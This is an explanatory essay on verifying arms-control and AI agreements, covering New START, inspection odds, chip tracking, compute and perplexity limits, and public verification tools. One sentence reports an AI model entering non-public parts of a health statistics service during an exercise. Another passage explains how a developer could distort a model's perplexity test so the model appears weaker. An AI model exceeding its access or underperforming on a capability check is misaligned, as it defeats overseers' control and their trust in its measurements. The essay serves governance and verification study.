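The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the main limits but stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. Inspections took place in only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years.

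Without them, American officials could not confirm for three years that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, though they never detected a large Russian build-up. They judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They were relying on satellites and other intelligence, and satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile.

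New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. American and Russian strategic arsenals now have no treaty limit for the first time since 1972. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump first called this a good idea, then said he wanted a better agreement that included China. China refuses to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller. The Pentagon puts China's warhead stockpile in the low 600s and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

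Six months later the two countries still had no limits and no talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the same month that there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

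The Federation of American Scientists doubts that inspectors will return soon. It suggests "Cooperative Technical Means", under which countries would agree to monitor each other's launchers and bombers with satellites and other remote sensors. This would be much better than nothing, but countries still wouldn't know for certain how many warheads each missile carries.

### How many inspections are enough

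Suppose a country declares 100 sites, 5 of them hide violations, and inspectors visit 18 at random. The chance that they miss all five is 82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96, or about 36 per cent. They therefore have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If the cheating continues and the inspectors choose a new random sample each year, the chance rises to 87 per cent over two years and 95 per cent over three.

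This assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation at the sites they visit. If they notice only half the time, their chance of detecting a violation in the first year falls to 38 per cent. That chance also falls when the cheating is concentrated at fewer sites. If only one site in 100 hides a violation, inspectors have an 18 per cent chance of reaching it in 18 visits.

New START's inspectors had an easier task in one respect, because they had only 35 Russian sites to cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If five of those sites had hidden violations, visits to 18 different sites would have reached at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. But at a missile base, inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile. If one in ten missiles there carried an extra warhead, they would usually have picked a missile without one.

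Inspections can deter cheating even if they don't always detect it. As with nuclear threats, a government has reason to hold back when the chance of detection exceeds *G*/(*G* + *H*), where *G* is now the gain from successful cheating and *H* the cost of being caught. If that chance is 64 per cent, the cost needs to be only a little more than half the gain. If detection has no consequences, *H* is zero, and even inspections that always detect cheating won't deter it.

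Random visits also reveal nothing about undeclared sites. States have to find those through satellites, spies and defectors, and by tracking the materials a secret site would need.

### Catching a violation in time

An agreement can fail even if inspectors catch the cheating. Suppose a violator's breakout time is 90 days. If inspectors need 60 days to detect the violation and governments need another 45 to decide what to do, the decision comes 15 days too late.

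Better inspections that cut detection to 30 days would bring the decision forward to day 75. Agreeing on responses in advance would do the same if it cut the decision to 15 days. Either way, governments would have 15 days left to act, and sanctions or a military build-up would take far longer than that to have any effect. Decisions are also likely to be slow when the evidence is ambiguous. The American finding about Russian warheads in 2024, for example, was qualified with both "probably" and "may", which made it a weak basis for confronting a nuclear power.

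Lengthening breakout time is often the best remedy, as New START's record shows. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

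Such a build-up would be dangerous, but it would not let either country escape retaliation, because the other's submarines would still be hidden. Breakout, in the sense of becoming able to escape retaliation, would take many years. New START could tolerate slow and imperfect checks because secure second-strike forces made cheating nearly worthless.

An AI agreement might have much less time. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a few months' lead could become overwhelming, 60 days of detection and 45 days of debate would use up most or all of that time.

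### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspections can make a country less safe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons. A rival has to see enough to be sure that a country isn't cheating, but the same information may show the rival what to attack. An agreement is possible only if a country can reveal enough for cheating to be detected and still be safe.

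One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence agencies used the United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq had much to hide in the early years, but its fear that inspectors were helping its enemies had some basis.

New START avoided the worst of this problem. Missile silos can't move, and satellites had located them long before inspectors arrived. Submarines depend on staying hidden at sea, and inspectors saw them only in port. Crews could also cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

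Very small arsenals would bring the problem back, because they need the most thorough inspections and are also the easiest to destroy. Better verification can make them safe only if the weapons are kept where an inspector can count them but an attacker can't hit them.

For AI, the greater danger of inspection is theft. An inspector who studies a training run closely enough to check it may learn how to repeat it, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build one.

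METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the American AI company Anthropic in October 2026. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to tell readers when a conclusion depended on something they could not see.

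That arrangement is useful to people who trust METR. Washington and Beijing would need an inspector that both trusted, or equipment that could check a rival's work without revealing it.

### Keeping track of AI chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. According to the paper, states verifying an AI agreement would have to check whether the work a country declares obeys the rules, and whether the country is doing any undeclared work, either in spare time at known data centres or at hidden ones.

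Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, that tracking chips is the most promising way to find hidden AI work. Developers can link many small data centres into one large system, so looking for suspicious buildings may not be enough. But few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory, count them again at the data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology and could start at once if governments let the inspectors in. Chips smuggled before the agreement would be much harder to trace.

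States could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 300 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could move the chip and have another machine answer in its place. Protecting the key against a government's engineers is the main unsolved problem.

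Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting". A data centre logs every job its chips run, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors subtract the time used by the declared jobs from the total chip time available and check whether enough is left for a secret training run.

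A small error in these accounts could hide a lot of computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar audit for AI companies and estimates that strong safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 6,000. Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. The 6,000 chips would need about 16 months to complete 10^26 operations but only seven weeks to complete 10^25, so whether the audit is good enough depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs.

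Breakout may be a greater danger than hidden work. If a government expelled the inspectors and used all 100,000 chips to train a forbidden model, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Its rivals would know immediately, but if they took 45 days to decide on a response, they would be too late. Keeping the chips in smaller, separate groups would give rivals more time.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to verify limits on AI training without inspecting any code. Chips that answer users' questions need to send out only small amounts of text, while chips that train a large model must constantly exchange huge amounts of data. An agreement could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. The chips could then still answer users' questions but would be inefficient at training large models. This would require only modest changes to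 existing equipment, but inspectors would have to watch the cables. Better methods of training across slow connections would also weaken the limit.

### Which AI checks are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in theory verify an agreement alone.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make each chip keep a trustworthy record of its work | Basic versions are common, but use between rival states is still research |
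| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to check how much computing took place | Research; inspectors would also need trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Ready to set up |
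| Interviews with staff | Look for lies and inconsistencies | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Spy on suspected violators | Already in use |

Confidential computing is a security feature that runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. Two countries could in principle use it to run an agreed safety test on a secret model and see only the result. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government that physically holds them.

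A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But they expected most of the mechanisms they studied to need years of research.

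Having several layers helps only if they fail separately. If six independent checks each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on staff who are willing to talk, so a project with a small, loyal workforce could defeat all of them at once.

These are also the layers that governments could use now, and their record is discouraging. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge workforce but went unexposed for well over a decade. An AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI does much of the research. Governments that wanted an agreement now should therefore rely mainly on counting chips and visiting data centres. Baker and colleagues think that rivals could eventually become confident in the technical layers too, but only after much more research,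 pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break them.

### Limits on computing power

A limit is worth checking only if it restrains something dangerous. The obvious thing to limit in AI is the number of operations used to train a model, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, without seeing the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

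Such thresholds are based on the assumption that more powerful models need more computing. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this was becoming less true, because companies had begun to improve models by other means, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*).

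On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published stronger evidence from the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. A treaty that banned training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed these models.

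In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's most powerful models had probably used more than 10^26 operations. If the dangerous abilities appear only in those models, a threshold could still catch them. Nesov's figures are guesses, but the argument is reasonable for the first country to reach a new ability. It is much weaker for countries that follow, since they can reach the same ability with better algorithms and fewer chips.

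Lowering the threshold compensates for better algorithms but creates much more work for inspectors. At the rate used earlier, completing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, while 10^25 takes about 3,200. Suppose 100 data centres in a country could exceed the higher threshold and 1,000 could exceed the lower one. If five sites are cheating in each case, 18 random visits have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one among the 100 sites but only a 9 per cent chance among the 1,000. Inspectors would need to visit about 180 of the 1,000 sites to have roughly the same chance as before.

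Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which data centres to watch, but a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

### Perplexity as a limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of how much computing AI uses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

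Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Researchers also report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called "loss". Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score that companies agree not to go below.

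One clear advantage of perplexity over a compute threshold is that it captures algorithmic progress, since a better algorithm lowers the perplexity a model reaches with the same chips. OpenAI faced a small version of the trade-off between openness and security when it chose to publish its own scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

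The proposal barely begins to set up a system of verification. Companies would declare their scores, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal is also addressed to companies, so a rival government would have even more reason to doubt the scores.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but raised three objections to relying on them: perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can easily manipulate it, and limiting it would push companies towards other kinds of training that may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes these objections in full.

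Kaplan's data support the first objection well. Developers pretrain a model to predict text, then measure its perplexity, which is calculated from its loss. After that, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, one of the company's reasoning models, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The companies measure loss on different texts and the tests varied, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large enough to matter.

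The measure can also overstate progress. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, but its models' capabilities have not shown a similar acceleration. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

Manipulation would be a serious problem between states. A developer under this kind of limit wants its model to look worse than it is. It could give random guesses a 20 per cent weight in each prediction during the test and remove them afterwards. This would raise the measured perplexity by up to 25 per cent. Inspectors could prevent this by running the test themselves on the real model, but they would need the kind of access that governments are most reluctant to give.

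A treaty needs a measure of capability that a distrustful rival can check. Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure than total training compute, and he may be right, but loss is harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, whereas to measure loss they must know exactly which model they are testing.

### Combining several limits

Kaplan would combine several measures, including what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

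Another option is to limit what chips are used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to establish a more durable agreement.

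A cap of this kind needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting some harmless work as capabilities research over letting dangerous work escape. That is a sensible rule for companies under one government. Between rival states, though, each disputed project would become a diplomatic quarrel, and an auditor would have to know what the research was about, which is what a rival would like to steal.

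The most workable agreement would probably limit chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, and use tests of finished models to decide how strict those limits should be. It would also need regular revision. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads stayed the same for fifteen years because a warhead did about as much damage in 2026 as in 2011. If better algorithms made AI training three times as efficient every year, then after fifteen years a single H100 could complete in about five hours a training run that once took 10^26 operations. Progress may well slow long before then, but even a few years at that rate would make a fixed limit obsolete. Rival governments would have to renegotiate their AI limits every year or two, but Washington and Moscow have so far failed to replace New START, even though they knew its expiry date five years in advance.

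## What the public can check for itself

Rival governments may both prefer to keep quiet about what their inspectors find. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and contaminated a wide area. The Soviet government hid the accident. The CIA learned of it within a few years and also kept it secret, and critics later suspected that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. Most of the world first heard about the explosion in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, who worked out many of the details from Soviet scientific papers on radioactive lakes and fish.

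In public verification, people outside governments can examine and test the evidence. Two leaders who have staked their reputations on a treaty both have a reason to overlook a violation, and citizens can object only if they find out. Small countries take no part in the talks between nuclear powers, though a nuclear winter would starve their people too. Over centuries, every agreement also passes to officials who did not make it and who need some way to test their predecessors' claims.

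### What a public check needs

Outsiders can check a promise if it has a published text, a measurable limit, a data source the parties don't control, and a consequence for breaking it. New START met these conditions only in part. Anyone could read its limits and count silos and bombers in satellite images, but the public had to rely on the two governments for the number of warheads.

If any one of the four is missing, a promise can be uncheckable or useless. A pledge to develop AI "responsibly" contains nothing anyone can measure. A well-documented violation changes little if no parliament, ally or court will act on it.

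### Satellite images

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China, using images from the commercial satellite company Planet. Builders had put large shelters over the holes, but the researchers could recognise the site because the shelters stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, and Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's Air University found a third near Ordos. Together the three fields contain about 320 silos, none of which China had announced.

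American intelligence agencies had almost certainly seen the silos already, but other governments, journalists and citizens could now inspect the evidence themselves, without relying on a leak from Washington.

The images could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos. If each missile could carry one to three warheads, then from the images alone, 320 closed silos could hold anywhere from no warheads to 960. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles. Satellites are also poor at tracking mobile launchers that have left their bases, and they cannot find submarines at sea.

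The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* describes Cooperative Technical Means, under which governments would display some of their weapons to satellites passing overhead. They would open silo doors to show whether there was a missile inside, and paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers so that analysts could tell them apart. They might also expose a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, so that analysts could count them in satellite photographs. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, could look for unusual traffic around warhead stores.

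A photograph can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, but it can still help check a limit on deployed warheads. A missile that displays three cones carries at most three warheads, so decoys only make a country look more heavily armed than it is. Timing is a greater weakness, because a crew could add warheads after the satellite had passed. Requesting displays at short notice would help, as short notice helped New START's inspectors.

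The proposal is for governments, but they could let anyone check by publishing the time and place of each display. Commercial satellites could then photograph the same open silo. These satellites are not fully independent of governments. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying, so outside monitors would be wise to buy from companies in several countries.

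### Seismic detection of nuclear tests

Universities and geological surveys around the world publish readings from their seismic stations. Independent seismologists can use these to locate a large underground explosion, such as a nuclear test, within minutes and estimate its size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but the organisation set up to verify it also runs a global network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Its member governments receive the full data.

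A common formula for explosions in hard rock is *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT. A one-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 4.5, which is hard to miss. If the testers set off the same bomb in a large underground cavity, the air absorbs much of the shock, and the explosion may look up to 70 times smaller. Its magnitude could be as low as about 3.1, and more than 100,000 earthquakes a year are at least that strong.

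In February 2026 the US government accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020, and an American official cited a tremor of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan. By the formula, a tremor of that size could come from an ordinary explosion of about 5 tonnes or a muffled one of nearly 400. The test-ban organisation replied that its network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that what it had recorded was far below that. The public data therefore neither confirm nor refute the accusation. They do rule out a secret programme of large tests, the kind a country would most need to develop a new type of hydrogen bomb.

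### Tracking AI data centres

Large AI data centres are easy to find because they need so much electricity and cooling. Since November 2025 the research group Epoch AI has published a database of the biggest ones, compiled from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its analysts count the cooling units outside a building, estimate how much heat they can remove, then use that to work out how much power the computers inside can draw.

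Analysts can roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from the power it draws. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. But newer chips do several times as much work with the same power, so an analyst who assumes the wrong chip may be off by a similar factor. When the database began, it covered only about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It is easier to build for the United States, where permits are often public, than for China.

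Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing, because a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a forbidden model. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* contrasts missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, with algorithms, whose capabilities are far harder to determine. Public tracking can therefore help verify limits on the size or number of data centres, but not limits on what AI can do.

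### Committing to a declaration in advance

Governments may refuse to publish a declaration because it would reveal where their weapons are. As a compromise, a government can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration now, called a commitment, and the declaration itself later.

A program called a hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string. When the government releases the declaration, anyone can run the same program on it and check that the result matches the string published earlier. If it does, the government has not rewritten the declaration since then.

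A short document needs extra protection. If a government published the fingerprint of a warhead count, such as 1,550, anyone could compute the fingerprints of every number up to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and find the match. The government therefore adds a long random string to the document before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the string along with the document.

Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten applied this to arms control in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A country would commit to a detailed list of its weapons and sites but open the list only in stages, as trust grew. Inspectors could ask to see the entry for one base and compare it with what they found there, without learning about the others. The country could not change the entry after committing to it, even to hide a lie.

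A commitment proves that a declaration existed by a certain date, but not that it is true. The government can also refuse to open the commitment, although everyone would notice the refusal. Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, once a widely used standard. A government that could do this could prepare an honest declaration and a false one with the same fingerprint, and later reveal whichever suited it. Over decades, the government would need to renew its commitments with a stronger function before the old one failed.

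### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Decoys are a much bigger problem when countries dismantle warheads than when they count deployed ones. A country could hand over a fake for destruction and keep the real weapon. Inspectors could catch this by looking inside, but no nuclear power will let a rival study its bomb designs.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that two objects are the same, and the proof works like this:

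1. The inspector chooses a warhead at random from a deployed missile to serve as the reference. A country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.
2. In private, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, which it says are identical. Each detector is a small tube of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles, and the owner puts some bubbles in beforehand. Where the reference warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 1,000 bubbles, the owner starts with 4,000. Where it would let through enough for 3,500, the owner starts with 1,500.
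3. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead due for destruction.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and into the detectors behind it.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector contains about 5,000, and the picture is blank.

An inspector can't learn anything about the design from the blank picture, because the starting bubbles cancel the warhead's shadow. But if the starting numbers were exact, the totals would vary more where more neutrons had passed through, and an inspector could learn something from the difference. The owner therefore varies the starting numbers at random too, so that the total in every detector fluctuates by about 70 whatever the warhead looks like.

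An owner who wants to pass off a fake could prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and another for the fake. If the coin toss matches each set with the object it was prepared for, both pictures are blank and the cheat passes. Otherwise both pictures show the discrepancy. The owner has to prepare the detectors before the toss, so the chance of passing is one half. With fresh detectors and a new toss each time, the chance of passing ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

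The method has worked in small experiments. In 2016 Philippe and colleagues used neutrons and bubble detectors to tell when arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes differed. In 2018 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used beams of high-energy photons to distinguish objects containing depleted uranium from imitations containing lead. This technique is more sensitive to which isotopes an object contains, which makes it harder to pass off a fake of the right shape and density. Neither team tested a real warhead. Two governments would also have to build or inspect the equipment together, since either might tamper with it.

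### Convincing people who weren't in the room

The inspector tossed the coin and so has good reason to believe the result. Someone who only reads the published record has much less reason to, because the inspector could have secretly told the owner in advance how each toss would come out. A fake would then have passed all ten rounds and left the same record of ten tosses and twenty blank pictures.

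The pictures reveal nothing about the warhead because anyone who knew the tosses in advance could have produced them without a real one. For the same reason, a record of the pictures doesn't prove by itself that the warhead was real. The test therefore works between rivals who distrust each other, but not for a public that suspects them of collusion.

Governments could close much of this gap by making the tosses public. The owner would first seal the detectors and publish commitments to their contents. Several countries would then each commit to a secret random number, and all would reveal their numbers at once. The first set of detectors would go behind the reference if the sum was odd, and the second set would if it was even. No one could predict the result as long as at least one country had chosen its number at random and kept it secret. A country that refused to reveal its number would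 spoil the draw, but everyone would know which country it was.

Each test would also need a public announcement beforehand. Otherwise, two colluding governments could repeat the ten rounds until they succeeded and publish only that result. With 1,000 secret attempts, a fake would have about a 62 per cent chance of passing at least once.

Public tosses still can't prove that the object on camera came from a missile, or that nobody had altered the detectors. Inspectors from several unfriendly countries would have to guard the objects and equipment throughout to prove those things. The public would then have to trust only that at least one of those countries would expose a fraud, which is much easier to believe than that Washington and Moscow would both be honest.

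### The American and Chinese AI pledges of 2026

The most recent promises about AI are much harder to check. President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended with separate American and Chinese statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

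The two governments' statements don't even use the same name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence". The Chinese statement kept the term "AI". Neither government published a definition of an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November they still hadn't announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release, but China's public summary didn't mention that.

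Earlier hotlines give some reason for concern. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Chinese officials did not answer calls after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A military telephone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be far too slow for a fast-moving AI incident.

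A better-known model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) traces to a 1987 American–Soviet agreement. The centres in Washington and Moscow stay open around the clock. They also had specific messages to send under arms-control treaties, such as New START's notices of bomber movements, so a missing message was informative. If nobody has defined an AI incident, silence on the new channel could mean either that no incident has happened or that a government has chosen not to report one.

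On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later mentioned only the launch of a "major military operation". Only the first description clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

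Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

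| What the public needs | September dialogue and incident channel | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A published text | Two short statements with different terms | None; only Bessent's description |
| A measurable limit | None; no definition of an incident | None; no definition of "major" or "involved" |
| Independent data | Some, from companies and victims | Almost none |
| A consequence | None announced | None announced |

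Publishing a text would have been easy. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders released a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the same day, stating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration contains no arms-control commitments, but anyone can read it.

The incident channel would be fairly easy to improve. The two governments could agree to report, within 24 hours, any case in which a model from one country gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other, and to publish the number of alerts each year. Victims and security companies would then provide an independent check. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had been Chinese, this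 rule would have required an alert. Nothing in the September statements requires one in such a case. The agreement could also require a government to publish an explanation if a victim revealed an incident it had failed to report.

Human control of weapons is much harder to check, because a drone that chose its own target looks the same from outside as one whose operator chose it. Human approval may also mean little, since an officer who approves 180 targets an hour has only 20 seconds for each. A useful rule would set a minimum review time, require a named officer to take responsibility, and have the armed forces keep a log of decisions. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day and open the relevant entries to an inquiry after a disputed attack. This would stop them from inventing a human decision afterwards, though not from writing false entries at the time.

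Until something like this exists, the Shenzhen understanding is a statement of intent that neither the public nor a rival can rely on. It may still be useful, since officers and officials can cite it when they argue against handing decisions to machines. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to write it down.

### Whether openness makes things worse

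Like inspections, published images could help an attacker. Pictures of silos and large data centres add little to what a major power's own satellites already show, though they may help terrorists or saboteurs. Publishing the positions of mobile missiles in real time would be dangerous, because their owner relies on those missiles surviving a first strike. Monitors can avoid this by counting launchers only in their garrisons, by delaying publication, or by having the owner lock in a secret record of the positions and reveal it after the launchers have moved.

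Exposure can also push leaders to escalate. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans in the Korean War. American leaders knew but kept it quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that would have been much harder to make in public.

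These are good arguments for private diplomacy in a crisis, but weaker ones for hiding routine facts about compliance, such as how many launchers a country has. Publishing those facts frequently may even make them less provocative, since a small excess reported every six months causes less alarm than the sudden discovery of hundreds of silos. If immediate exposure would be dangerous, governments could commit to the evidence at once and release it ten years later. Leaders would have room to compromise, but would know that they could not hide their actions forever.

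The third danger is false evidence. After a missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that it said implicated Ukrainian forces. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry had given its images false dates, partly because they showed vegetation that was no longer there on the day of the attack. AI has since made forgery much easier, but a fake image of a missile base can still be checked against the archives of other satellite companies, where the base would be missing.

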